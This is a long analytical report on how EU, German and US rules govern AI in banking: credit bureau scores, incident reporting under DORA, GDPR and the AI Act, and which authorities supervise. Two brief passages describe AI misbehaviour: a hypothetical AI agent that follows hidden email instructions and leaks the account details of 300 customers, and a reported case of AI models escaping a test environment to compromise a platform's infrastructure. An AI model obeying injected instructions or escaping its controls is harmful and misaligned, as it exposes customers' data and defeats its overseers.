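A credit bureau that uses AI to produce its scores is the provider of a high-risk system under the AI Act. Unlike a bank, it probably cannot use the Act's provisions on deemed compliance, and it may answer to a different market surveillance authority than its customers do.

Data protection law has so far done the most to make credit bureaus answerable for their scores. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Two rulings by the EU Court of Justice established what this means for credit bureaus.

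The ruling of December 2023 concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's information. The applicant asked SCHUFA for the data it held. SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained its method in general terms, but withheld the weights it gave to each piece of information as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

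The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that the applicant would otherwise have no effective protection. The bank usually cannot explain the score behind its final decision, and the bureau, which can, could say that it made no decision. The Court left the German court to decide whether a national law on scoring provided a valid exception.

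The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the bureau's automated assessment had found her not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the bureau had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed with one fewer missed payment. If the bureau believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much she may see.

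These rights apply whether or not a score comes from AI, so they cover SCHUFA's scores even if logistic regression, which SCHUFA has said it uses, does not count as AI under the AI Act. Only the applicant can use these rights, however. Neither ruling entitles a lender to see how a bureau's score works, although CCD2 requires the lender to explain an automated credit assessment and its logic to the applicant. She may therefore learn more about her score from the bureau than the bank that refused her can.

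Britain's FCA supervises credit bureaus directly, because companies need its authorisation to provide credit references. In 2023 it fined the British arm of Equifax, one of the largest bureaus, about £11 million for failing to oversee consumer data that it had sent to its American parent, where hackers later accessed it. EU law has no equivalent authorisation for bureaus, although a member state could introduce one.

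From December 2027 the AI Act will narrow the difference between what the applicant can find out and what the bank can. A bureau that sells an AI-based score will have to give lenders instructions for use, including the information they need to interpret the score. The grace period delays this requirement for scores already on the market, so a lender that wants the instructions sooner has to negotiate for them.

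## Who must be told when an AI system in a bank fails?

A bank whose AI system fails may have to report the failure under three EU laws. DORA covers technology failures, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers breaches of personal data, and the AI Act covers certain harms from high-risk systems. A single event can fall under all three laws or under none.

| | DORA | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
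| What triggers a report | A major technology incident | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | A serious incident with a high-risk system |
| Who reports | The bank | The bank | The provider, whom the deployer must warn |
| Who receives the report | The financial supervisor | The data protection authority | The market surveillance authority |
| First deadline | Four hours after the bank classifies the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after it notices the incident | 72 hours after the bank notices the breach | 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 if someone has died, two for some large-scale incidents |
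| Later reports | An intermediate report within 72 hours and a final one within a further month | Missing details as the bank learns them | Missing details, if the first report was incomplete |
| Must the bank tell customers? | Yes, if the incident affects their financial interests | Yes, if the breach puts them at high risk | No |
| Start | January 2025 | May 2018 | December 2027 for credit scoring |

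### DORA looks for interruptions

Under DORA, an incident is an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's network and information systems and harms its data or services. Security includes availability, so a crashed server counts as well as a break-in. Delegated Regulation 2024/1772 defines which incidents are major. The incident must affect critical services and normally meet at least two of six thresholds:

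- **Clients:** it affects more than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 clients. Similar limits apply to transactions and to other financial firms.
- **Duration:** it lasts more than 24 hours, or a service that supports a critical function is down for more than two hours.
- **Geography:** it affects at least two member states.
- **Data:** it damages or exposes data in a way that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to comply with the law.
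- **Reputation:** it attracts media coverage or repeated complaints, for example.
- **Cost:** it costs the firm more than €100,000.

A malicious break-in that affects critical services and may lead to data losses is major even if it meets no other threshold. Smaller failures with the same apparent cause count together if at least two happen within six months.

The European Supervisory Authorities (EBA, EIOPA and ESMA) published the first annual figures in their *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents for 2025, and more than 60% of these affected banks, an average of 0.57 per bank. Most incidents qualified as major because of how long they lasted or how many clients, transactions or other firms they affected, but almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients, if any.

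One peak in the figures came from the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. The large banks' data centres kept running on generators, but customers lost their internet connections and shops' card terminals failed. DORA therefore works well when customers suddenly cannot reach a service, even if the fault is outside the bank.

Firms choose the cause of an incident from five categories: malicious action, process failure, system failure, human error and external event. A faulty credit model could fit several of these, so the published totals do not show how many incidents involved AI.

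### The AI Act looks for harm

Article 3(49) of the AI Act lists four kinds of serious incident. An AI system must have directly or indirectly led to one of the following:

- someone's death or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

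For a credit model, the third type of incident, an infringement of fundamental rights, matters most. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), providers would have to report only infringements that significantly interfere with these rights on a large scale, such as when a scoring system excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods. In May 2026 the Commission's website still had only this draft.

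The Commission does not define "large scale". In its *Consultation Response Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), AFME, the trade body for large banks, objected that other passages of the draft guidance seem to cover single cases. One example is a person refused a loan because a scoring system wrongly flagged her as unreliable. AFME asked for an objective measure like the one the Commission offers for damaged property, where the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price.

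If the bank bought the system, Article 26(5) requires it to inform the provider immediately, and then the market surveillance authority. The Commission reads "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the bank takes over the provider's reporting duties. AFME asked why the bank gets one day when the provider gets fifteen. A likely reason is that the bank only has to pass on what it has seen, while the provider has to work out whether the system caused the harm. The provider gets only two days if, for example, it commits the same infringement in at least three member states at once.

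The provider must also investigate the incident, but until it has informed the authorities, Article 73(6) forbids it to alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's examples of such alterations include software updates and changes to logs. AFME replied that fixing an incident usually involves such changes, and asked for a ban only on those that may "significantly affect" the investigation. A bank that discovers discrimination in its own model can avoid most of this problem by saving a copy of the old version and sending a short first report before repairing the model.

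The AI Act's grace period for existing models also applies to incident reports. While the grace period covers the bank's scoring model, the Act does not require a report, no matter how many people the model wrongly rejects.

### Does DORA replace the AI Act's reports?

If the provider of a system such as credit scoring already has "equivalent" reporting duties under other EU law, Article 73(9) requires it to report only the incidents that breach fundamental rights law.

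The European Commission's draft treats DORA's reporting rules as equivalent to the AI Act's because DORA has a reporting duty, standard templates and detailed instructions, but it does not compare the events that the two laws cover. The key sentence in the draft is also garbled, because it makes the relief depend on whether AI systems "are considered financial entities", which no AI system is.

AFME proposed to refer instead to technology systems that financial firms deploy. The sentence would then make sense, but the change would also affect who benefits. The relief in Article 73(9) depends on the provider's own duties. A software firm that sells a loan-assessment tool is not a financial firm under DORA, so it must report all four kinds of serious incident. With AFME's wording, it could claim the relief because its customer is a bank, and so could a credit bureau.

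DORA is a poor substitute when an AI system seriously harms one person. Suppose a health insurer's pricing model misreads a blood test and quotes a woman a premium she cannot afford. She postpones an operation and ends up in hospital. Under the Commission's draft, hospital treatment can count as serious harm and an indirect cause is enough, so the insurer would normally have to report the case. If DORA counts as equivalent, the insurer has to report it only if the case also involves a large-scale breach of fundamental rights. DORA itself would probably not require a report, because only one customer was affected and every computer was working.

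The relief does little to weaken incident reporting for credit scoring, because a wrongly refused loan rarely injures anyone or damages property. Discrimination, the most important harm in this area, must still be reported.

AFME wants to remove that duty too where the GDPR already covers an incident. It told the Commission that, apart from breaches of fundamental rights, it could not identify any incident that would fall outside DORA, the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act. It said reports on those breaches would duplicate GDPR reports. Its example is a fault that makes the data on customers from one area incomplete, so that the model repeatedly misjudges them.

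A personal data breach under the GDPR requires a failure of security that destroys, alters or exposes data. There is no such failure when a bank's model reads every postcode correctly but refuses most applicants from minority neighbourhoods. The Commission gives a nearly identical case as an example of a reportable incident. If the Commission adopted AFME's proposal in full, the bank might not have to report the discrimination to anyone.

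### Four failures

Consider four invented failures at the Spanish bank in 2028, when its credit model is subject to the AI Act.

1. A cloud company's data centre fails, and the bank cannot decide on loans for six hours.
2. A supplier that reads payslips for the bank starts to label maternity pay as a benefit instead of salary. The credit model ignores benefits, so for three months it underestimates the income of women who have recently had a child.
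3. The bank's chatbot tells 6,000 customers that they can repay their loans early for free. In fact there is a fee.
4. A criminal sends the bank an email with hidden instructions. An AI agent that answers account enquiries follows them and sends him the account details of 300 customers.

| Failure | DORA | AI Act | GDPR | Reports by the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud outage | Yes | No | Probably not | One |
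| Mislabelled maternity pay | Depends on how the bank classifies it | Yes, if the scale is large enough | Probably not | None, one or two |
| Wrong fee information | Probably not | No | No | Perhaps none |
| Tricked AI agent | Yes | No | Yes | Two |

The outage is the easy case, because it lasts more than two hours and stops what is almost certainly a critical function. It probably meets the client threshold too, because nobody who applies during those hours gets a decision. The bank must report it within a day at the latest.

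Suppose the bank receives 12,000 applications during the three months in which it misreads maternity pay, and 480 of them come from the women affected. Their approval rate drops from 65% to 35%, so the bank wrongly refuses 144 women, about eleven a week. The approval rate for all applicants falls by only 1.2 percentage points, which could be mistaken for ordinary fluctuation. The six-hour outage, by comparison, delays about 65 decisions until the evening.

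The error meets DORA's duration threshold because it lasted three months, far longer than 24 hours. The client threshold is harder to meet because the error affects only 4% of applicants, and applicants without an account may not count as clients at all. The error would have to meet a second threshold, most plausibly the one on data. For that, the bank would have to accept that the mislabelled pay is damaged data and that the damage prevents it from complying with the law. But it could decide that no system was compromised and that the supplier merely changed a label.

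The AI Act fits this failure better. EU law forbids lenders from treating women worse because of maternity, so the refusals breach a duty that protects fundamental rights. The bank is the first to judge whether 144 refusals are a large-scale breach, and the Commission's draft gives it no numerical threshold.

The bank also has to notice the error, and unequal treatment does not set off alarms the way an outage does. The deadlines in all three laws start when the bank or the provider becomes aware of a problem, so a bank that never compares approval rates between groups can leave unequal treatment unreported without missing a deadline. The AI Act's duty to monitor a system after launch is therefore as important here as the duty to report.

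The chatbot case shows that a failure can be expensive without being reportable. If 2,000 of the customers repay early and the bank waives an average fee of €60, the mistake costs it €120,000, which is above DORA's cost threshold. Repeated complaints could also meet the threshold for reputation. But the chatbot was available and nobody broke into it, so the bank could reasonably conclude that its security was not compromised and there was no incident to classify. The chatbot is not high-risk under the AI Act, and a fee is not personal data. An authority might learn of the mistake only from customers' complaints.

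The tricked agent leads to the most reports. DORA's rule on malicious access probably applies, so it doesn't matter that only 300 customers are affected. The bank also has to inform the data protection authority. It probably has to inform the customers as well, because criminals can use account details for fraud.

If the bank bought the agent, the agent's maker may also have to report. Since 11 September 2026, makers of digital products have had to report weaknesses that attackers are actively exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.

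Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) describe the disclosure in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* and argue that the incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A bank that uses such a model has no part in these reports.

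### Do several reports distract the people who should fix the problem?

Suppose the bank discovers the agent's leak at 9 a.m. on a Monday and classifies it as a major incident at noon. The first DORA report is due by 4 p.m. that day, and the GDPR report by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If the bank sends the first DORA report at 4 p.m., the intermediate one is due by 4 p.m. on Thursday. The engineers who understand the leak have to supply facts for both Thursday reports while they are still closing it.

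Industry objects to overlapping reporting duties. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting*, describes fragmented reporting as adding stress in the hours and days after an attack. At a March 2026 seminar, summarised in Eurofi's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), an industry speaker warned that a firm could have to report one failure under both DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act without managing its risks any better.

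Neither source measures how much time the reports take, but the 2025 figures are indirect evidence that even one report is difficult. By 5 February 2026, the European Supervisory Authorities had received no final report on about 15% of the major incidents of 2025. Some firms had entered dates in the field for the money they had recovered. These problems may be temporary, since 2025 was DORA's first year. The average bank also has one major incident every 21 months, so it does not fill in these forms often, although a large bank probably does so much more often.

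The argument for separate reports is that the authorities use them for different purposes. The financial supervisor needs to know within hours whether the bank can still lend and make payments, and whether other banks have the same problem. The data protection authority needs to know whose data leaked, to judge whether those people need a warning. If a credit model is biased, the market surveillance authority needs to know which version was running and which applicants it refused. The authority then has seven days to act and must inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights.

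The reports do share some facts, such as when the failure began, what caused it and how many people it affected, and no authority benefits from asking for the same facts three times. AFME itself suggested a small improvement: putting the GDPR notification number on the AI Act form so that authorities can match the two. Because the AI Act allows 15 days for its full report, writing it rarely takes time away from the emergency work. Distraction is therefore a strong reason not to require three different forms in the first three days, but a weak reason to exempt banks from telling the market surveillance authority.

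### The single entry point

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single EU portal for incident reports as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package on data protection and cybersecurity. The package is not yet law and is separate from the AI Act amendments of July 2026. A firm would submit each report once, and the portal would pass it to every authority entitled to it. The Commission also proposed to limit GDPR reports to breaches likely to put people at high risk and to extend the reporting deadline to 96 hours.

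According to *Regulatory Simplification*, a commentary by the telecoms company Telefónica, the portal would cover reports under DORA, the GDPR and several cybersecurity laws, but not yet AI incident reports. The technology trade body DIGITALEUROPE (2026) asked lawmakers to add the AI Act and to require one harmonised template. AFME had already asked for AI Act reports to go through any future EU hub.

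The European Central Bank (2026) supports simpler reporting but asked lawmakers, in an opinion of 10 March, to leave DORA out of the proposal. It gave three reasons:

- The portal would not save much work. A bank would still have to prepare different reports under the GDPR and DORA, with different definitions and templates, and would merely send them to the same address.
- A DORA report can set off crisis procedures, so an additional system between the bank and its supervisor could cause delay at the worst moment.
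- Banks and supervisors have only just paid for DORA's reporting system, which had already replaced several older duties.

The ECB proposed running the portal and DORA's system separately at first and deciding later how to combine them. Its first reason matters most for AI, because a shared portal would not reconcile the different definitions of an incident. The bank would still have to decide whether mislabelled maternity pay is an incident under DORA, the AI Act, both or neither.

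The ECB also faces duplicate reporting itself, because it and the national central banks are jointly responsible for the personal data in some shared systems. It calculated that a single breach in one of these systems could lead to up to 22 notifications, probably similar or identical, and asked for the option of sending one on behalf of all the central banks responsible. So it would like to use the portal for data breaches but keep DORA's technology incidents out of it.

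France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden objected to the portal for other reasons in their *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). They argued that firms trust their national cybersecurity teams, which both take their reports and help them during attacks, and warned that a central store of incident reports from 27 countries would be an attractive target for attackers. They wanted an EU website that directs firms to the right national authority, followed by common deadlines, templates and definitions.

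The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, largely took this route in its negotiating position of 21 October 2026. It replaced the EU portal with one entry point in each member state and an EU information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The position also contains provisions towards a harmonised notification framework, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

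Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has a position. Its internal talks paused after a split within its largest group, the European People's Party, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv. Until negotiations produce an agreement, a bank must keep sending its DORA and GDPR reports separately.

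## Which authority checks a bank's AI, and can authorities share what they learn?

An incident report helps only if it reaches an authority that can act on it. For a bank's high-risk AI, Article 74(6) of the AI Act gives that power to the national authority that already supervises the bank under financial law. If the Spanish bank's credit model refuses too many people from one district, the Bank of Spain, as the default market surveillance authority, can demand the test data and order the bank to correct the model.

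Article 74(6) covers only high-risk systems that a regulated financial institution supplies or uses in direct connection with its financial services. This includes the scoring model. The bank's recruitment software is also high-risk, but hiring is not a financial service, so another authority checks it. The chatbot serves the bank's customers but is not high-risk, so each member state decides who checks it.

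Article 74(7) also lets a member state choose a different authority for the high-risk systems, in appropriate circumstances and if it ensures coordination. A member state might consider this because a banking supervisor has less experience in judging fairness, although it knows how credit models work and already sends inspectors to the bank.

The Act requires an independent authority, which the law professor Langenbucher (2024), in *Artificial intelligence*, described as a challenge for Germany, where the financial supervisor BaFin answers to the finance ministry. German lawmakers later created an independent chamber for AI in policing, migration and the courts, but not for AI in finance. That seems defensible, since the state uses police software itself but usually only supervises the software banks use.

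### Germany gives the job to BaFin

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. Germany was almost a year late. The Bundestag adopted the necessary law on 11 June 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), and it took effect on 29 July.

BaFin now covers banks, insurers, payment firms, investment firms and some twenty other types of institution. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms and energy, covers whatever the law does not assign to another authority. Bundesnetzagentur (2026) describes this as a hybrid model that gives oversight to the authority with the most relevant expertise and lets companies keep their existing contacts.

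Germany's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) goes further than Article 74(6) by having BaFin check every AI system directly connected with a regulated financial activity, whatever its risk class, including a bank's chatbot. Reuters' *Germany's financial watchdog to monitor AI use at banks and insurers* reports that BaFin will check whether firms are open about their chatbots and that it can impose fines.

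BaFin will also monitor credit scoring, but the high-risk duties for this use do not apply until 2 December 2027. It is starting with transparency, banned practices and staff training in AI, according to Starling Insights, a publication on financial supervision. BaFin will review samples of widely used applications and does not plan to examine every system.

German banks like having BaFin as their authority but object to the limits of its role. Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft, which represents the country's banking associations, complained that the government's draft still divided responsibility between BaFin and the Bundesnetzagentur, and the enacted law keeps the division. The division is easy to apply to a credit score or a recruitment tool, but harder to apply to a general assistant that summarises both loan files and job applications, because each use could fall to a different authority.

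Still, both authorities enforce the same Act, and the law sets up a centre at the Bundesnetzagentur to promote uniform answers to legal questions that affect several sectors. Having two contacts is a nuisance for a bank, but less serious than having two authorities judge the same model by different laws.

Some credit and insurance firms fall outside BaFin's remit. The law excludes insurance, investment and mortgage brokers, whom local bodies license, so the Bundesnetzagentur would check a mortgage broker's scoring tool while BaFin checks a bank's. Credit bureaus are not on BaFin's list either. But BaFin is responsible for AI systems that its firms "use", so it could claim authority over a bureau's score when a bank relies on it. The Bundesnetzagentur would be responsible when a mobile phone company relies on the same score. The law does not say what happens if the two authorities disagree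 about the score.

BaFin's double role could also reduce duplicate cybersecurity work for banks. Complying with DORA does not count towards the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but BaFin enforces DORA and will write its own criteria for checking the AI Act's requirements at financial firms. Those criteria need the agreement of the Bundesnetzagentur and of the future authority for the Cyber Resilience Act. BaFin could accept evidence that a bank has already produced for DORA, so long as it covers attacks specific to AI.

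The German fines show which duties lawmakers took most seriously. Under the AI Act, breaches of the main high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In Germany, a bank that skips the fundamental rights assessment, or refuses an applicant the explanation that Article 86 requires, risks a fine of at most €50,000, which for a large bank could be less than the cost of the assessment.

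The government must review the new structure within 18 months, by late January 2028. The high-risk duties for credit scoring will then be less than two months old, so the review will contain little about them. A second review is due by July 2029.

### Luxembourg and Sweden divide the work differently

Luxembourg has separate supervisors for banks and insurers. National Law Review's *EU and Luxembourg Update on the European Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a bill, before parliament in January 2026, under which each would check AI in its own sector. An audiovisual authority would handle certain transparency and media matters. If a bank in Luxembourg sold a car loan together with life cover, the banking supervisor would check the credit score and the insurance supervisor would check the price of the cover.

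In August 2026, Sweden was still deciding which authorities would supervise AI, according to *FI rustas för att granska bankernas AI* (Colliander, 2026). A government inquiry had proposed that the telecoms authority take the lead and that the privacy authority and Finansinspektionen, the financial supervisor, share responsibility for high-risk systems. Finansinspektionen supports its part of the plan. The government intends to appoint it and has proposed extra funding.

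| | Germany | Luxembourg | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 29 July 2026 | Bill in January 2026 | Proposal in August 2026 |
| Credit score | BaFin | Financial supervisor | Finansinspektionen |
| Health insurance price | BaFin | Insurance supervisor | Finansinspektionen |
| Chatbot's disclosure | BaFin | Possibly the audiovisual authority | Probably the telecoms authority |

The last row matters most today, because the disclosure duty has applied since August 2026. A bank that offers the same chatbot in all three countries may have to explain it to a financial supervisor in one, a media regulator in another and a telecoms regulator in the third.

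### The AI Office takes over some systems

The Commission's AI Office already supervised general-purpose AI models. In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU rewrote Article 75(1) to give the Office exclusive competence over systems built on those models if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both. One exception is for systems provided by financial institutions, but only insofar as they fall under Article 74(6), which covers high-risk systems directly connected with financial services.

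The AI Office supervises the provider of such a system, but it supervises the deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group. Whether it supervises a bank that deploys the system therefore depends on where the bank gets its AI.

| What the bank uses | Who checks the provider | Who checks the bank's use |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that the bank built on a rented language model | National authority (the bank is the provider) | National authority |
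| A finished assistant that the model's maker sells under its own name | AI Office | National authority |
| A credit scoring tool from the model's maker | AI Office | Financial supervisor |
| A credit scoring tool from a software firm that rents the model | National authority | Financial supervisor |
| A chatbot built on the bank's own general-purpose model | AI Office | AI Office |
| A credit score built on the bank's own general-purpose model | Financial supervisor | Financial supervisor |

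The finished assistant is probably the most common case involving the AI Office. A chatbot's provider must build in the disclosure. If the provider is the model's maker and the disclosure is missing, BaFin cannot order the maker to add it. BaFin can ask the AI Office to look into the matter, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why. In the meantime, it would be sensible for the bank to put a notice next to the chat window.

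The financial exception does not cover a credit scoring tool supplied by the company that made its underlying model, because that company is not a financial institution. The tool would then have two supervisors. The AI Office would check whether the company had examined the training data for bias, and the financial supervisor would check whether the bank followed the instructions and assigned competent staff.

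Incident reports about such a tool would also take a longer route. The maker would report to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the authority in the country where the maker or its legal representative is based. If an American developer has its representative in Dublin, an Irish authority would hear about Spanish applicants whom the tool wrongly refused. The Spanish authority would find out only if the bank warned it or the AI Office chose to tell it.

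As the last two rows show, a bank that trained its own general-purpose model would answer to the AI Office for its chatbot and to its financial supervisor for its credit-scoring system, even though both run on the same model. Few banks train such models, so this will rarely matter.

### The ECB stays outside the AI Act

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises large banks but is not their market surveillance authority under the AI Act. The German law gives that role to BaFin even for these banks. In its March 2026 opinion, the ECB wrote that conformity assessments, finding breaches and enforcing the AI Act are tasks for market surveillance authorities. Its own mandate covers only the prudential supervision of banks.

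A small German bank therefore answers to BaFin for both its capital and its AI, while a large one answers to the ECB for capital and to BaFin for AI. The consultancy usd's *Bafin to Supervise AI in the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that BaFin intends to align its checks under the AI Act closely with its ongoing prudential supervision. This should be easiest at small banks, where BaFin does both.

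Article 74(7) requires market surveillance authorities that supervise banks within the euro area's common supervisory system to report to the ECB, without delay, anything they find that may interest it as a supervisor. The German law accordingly allows BaFin's staff to pass business secrets to the ECB and to Germany's central bank, which helps to supervise banks.

The duty to report to the ECB under Article 74(7) applies only to authorities that supervise banks. If a member state gives AI supervision to its telecoms regulator, that regulator is not covered. The ECB asked lawmakers to extend the duty to such authorities. Sweden is outside the common system of bank supervision, so Finansinspektionen would not have the duty either.

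The Act has no comparable provision for sharing information in the other direction. The ECB asked for an explicit legal basis to share relevant supervisory information, such as how banks govern their AI systems and manage the risks, with market surveillance authorities that need it, subject to professional secrecy. It also asked for a similar arrangement between national banking supervisors and market surveillance authorities, and said that without a clear legal basis it was unclear how coordination could work in practice.

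Suppose that in 2028 an ECB inspector finds that the capital model of a large German bank greatly overestimates defaults in a poor district. The error is on the cautious side, so she records it as minor. If the bank also uses these estimates to refuse applicants, they could be evidence of discrimination. BaFin's AI team would want to see them, but the inspector has no clear legal basis for sending them.

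### Deemed compliance depends on an authority that looks for something else

Deemed compliance makes the missing information matter more. The ECB welcomed the principle because it spares banks double reporting and conflicting supervisory views. But the ECB also wrote that prudential supervisors generally "will not or cannot" review AI Act requirements or pursue breaches of them. Deemed compliance therefore leaves a weakness in enforcement.

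Financial law replaces some of the quality management requirements, including those on the bank's procedures for testing its models. Those procedures might require tests of total defaults and of each risk grade, but no comparison between districts or between men and women. The ECB could reasonably find them good enough to keep the bank sound. The market surveillance authority could object that they would never detect discrimination, but the bank could reply that the law treats its duty on testing procedures as met. Neither authority would then have examined whether the procedures protect applicants.

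The waiver covers only procedures, so the market surveillance authority could still act against a model that discriminates. However, it would have less power to require procedures that would have prevented the discrimination.

The weakness is greater when a bank buys its credit model, because the Act then waives the bank's duty to monitor it. The software firm must still monitor the model after launch, but it needs data from its customers to do so. The bank sees every refusal, but financial law mainly requires it to watch for losses. A sudden fall in approvals for women returning from maternity leave would not show up as a loss in a risk report.

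The market surveillance authority may also not know whether a bank still qualifies for deemed compliance, which applies only if the bank actually follows the governance rules. If the ECB finds that a bank's governance is poor, the bank has to meet the AI Act's requirements directly. But the ECB has no explicit legal basis for telling the market surveillance authority, which may go on treating those requirements as met unless the ECB publishes a penalty.

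### Did lawmakers open another channel?

The July 2026 amendments did not grant the ECB's request. They change Article 72 and then Article 75, leaving Article 74 as it was. Several other provisions deal with cooperation, but none of them clearly fills the gap:

- Article 74(10), which is unchanged, tells member states to facilitate coordination between market surveillance authorities and other national authorities. The ECB is an EU institution.
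- Article 70(8) now requires national authorities that plan to issue guidance in an area covered by other EU law to consult the national authorities for that law, as appropriate. This could prevent contradictory guidance, but it does not cover information about a particular bank.
- Article 75(1b) requires the authorities that apply the AI Act to assist the AI Office. The ECB says it does not apply the Act.
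- Article 77(1b) requires market surveillance authorities to exchange information with bodies that protect fundamental rights. Banking supervision is not such a body's task.

Staff may bring some knowledge from banking supervision to AI supervision. The ECB examines each large bank through a joint team that includes people from the national supervisor, so some BaFin employees will have read the ECB's findings on German banks. But banking law limits the use of confidential supervisory information to listed purposes, such as checking whether a bank meets the conditions of its licence, and does not mention the AI Act. A BaFin employee who passed one of these findings to a colleague in the AI team would take a legal risk.

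The most practical way to get the information is from the bank. A market surveillance authority can demand a high-risk system's documentation and data, including the bank's own test results. BaFin could therefore obtain the figures for the poor district without the ECB's help. But it would have to know what to ask for, and it plans to work from samples.

### Data protection authorities and equality bodies

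Data protection authorities can act sooner than the others because the General Data Protection Regulation already applies to credit scoring, and the AI Act's grace period does not affect it. Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen*, an article by a German privacy consultancy, argues that data protection authorities usually matter more to companies using AI than the Bundesnetzagentur does. The consultancy has a commercial interest in this view because it sells data protection advice, but for credit scoring the argument is convincing at least until December 2027.

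Under the German law, BaFin must involve the data protection authorities when a case concerns their field. BaFin and these authorities may exchange personal data and business secrets if their tasks under the AI Act strictly require it, and each may use the information in its own proceedings. The ECB wanted a similar arrangement for itself.

Article 77 lets national bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as an equality body investigating a bank for discrimination, request the information and documentation that the AI Act requires if they need it for their work. Since July 2026, the equality body has had to send this request to the market surveillance authority, which must grant access without undue delay and, if necessary, obtain the documents from the bank. The equality body can still ask the bank directly if other laws allow it. If the documents are not enough to establish whether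 the bank discriminated, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system.

When an equality body requests documents through a financial supervisor such as BaFin, the supervisor knows which documents exist and can explain them, which is useful if the equality body has no statisticians. But the equality body has to wait if the supervisor is slow, and it cannot be sure that it has received everything.

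Deemed compliance may also limit what an equality body can see. Article 77 covers documents that a bank creates or keeps under the AI Act. The technical documentation for the credit model is covered, even though the bank stores it with its financial records. But the bank's general procedures for testing and data management exist because of financial law, so the bank could argue that Article 77 does not cover them.

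### Who may see what for one credit model

A refused applicant in Germany can complain without knowing which authority is responsible. She can write to the Bundesnetzagentur, which forwards her complaint to BaFin and tells her it has done so. If the case also concerns a fundamental rights body, the Bundesnetzagentur forwards it there too.

The table shows how information about a large German bank's credit model could flow starting in December 2027, if the bank built the model itself and the grace period does not cover it.

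| From | To | What may pass |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | ECB | Whatever the ECB needs to judge the bank's capital and governance |
| Bank | BaFin's AI team | Technical documentation, data sets, logs and the fundamental rights assessment |
| Bank | Applicant | An explanation of her own decision |
| BaFin's AI team | ECB | Anything that may matter for banking supervision (BaFin must report it) |
| ECB | BaFin's AI team | No explicit legal basis |
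| BaFin's AI team | Data protection authority, and back | What their tasks under the AI Act strictly require |
| BaFin's AI team | Fundamental rights body | AI Act documents, on request |
| ECB | Fundamental rights body | The AI Act does not provide for it |
| Bundesnetzagentur | BaFin's AI team | Complaints from applicants |

The ECB inspector's finding about the poor district would therefore stay in her file. BaFin's AI team would learn of the error only if it asked the bank for the same figures, or if enough people from the district complained.

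## What happens where financial rules carry most of the load, as in the United States and Britain?

Neither the United States nor Britain has a national law like the AI Act. A bank in either country answers for its credit models mainly to the supervisors it already has, under rules on models, lending and suppliers. This avoids most of the duplication that an EU bank faces. Whether loan applicants are as well protected as in the EU depends on what the older rules cover, and in April 2026 American regulators decided that their main guidance on models would not cover generative AI.

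### What American regulators changed in 2026

For 15 years, American banks based their model controls on SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve issued in 2011 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, contains the new text. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, announces it to national banks.

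Much of the older practice survives. The agencies still expect a bank to test a model, normally before its first use, and to compare its predictions with what later happened. They also still describe "effective challenge", in which independent experts examine a model and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

The new guidance is aimed at fewer banks than the 2011 guidance, which the FDIC had applied to banks with $1 billion or more in assets. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to matter to a smaller bank only if that bank relies heavily on models or does unusual business.

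It also covers fewer tools. The 2011 definition of a model covered any quantitative method that used statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The agencies have now added the word "complex" and dropped mathematical theories. They also exclude simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A machine-learning credit score is still a model, but a program that rejects every applicant whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income probably isn't, even if it decides more applications.

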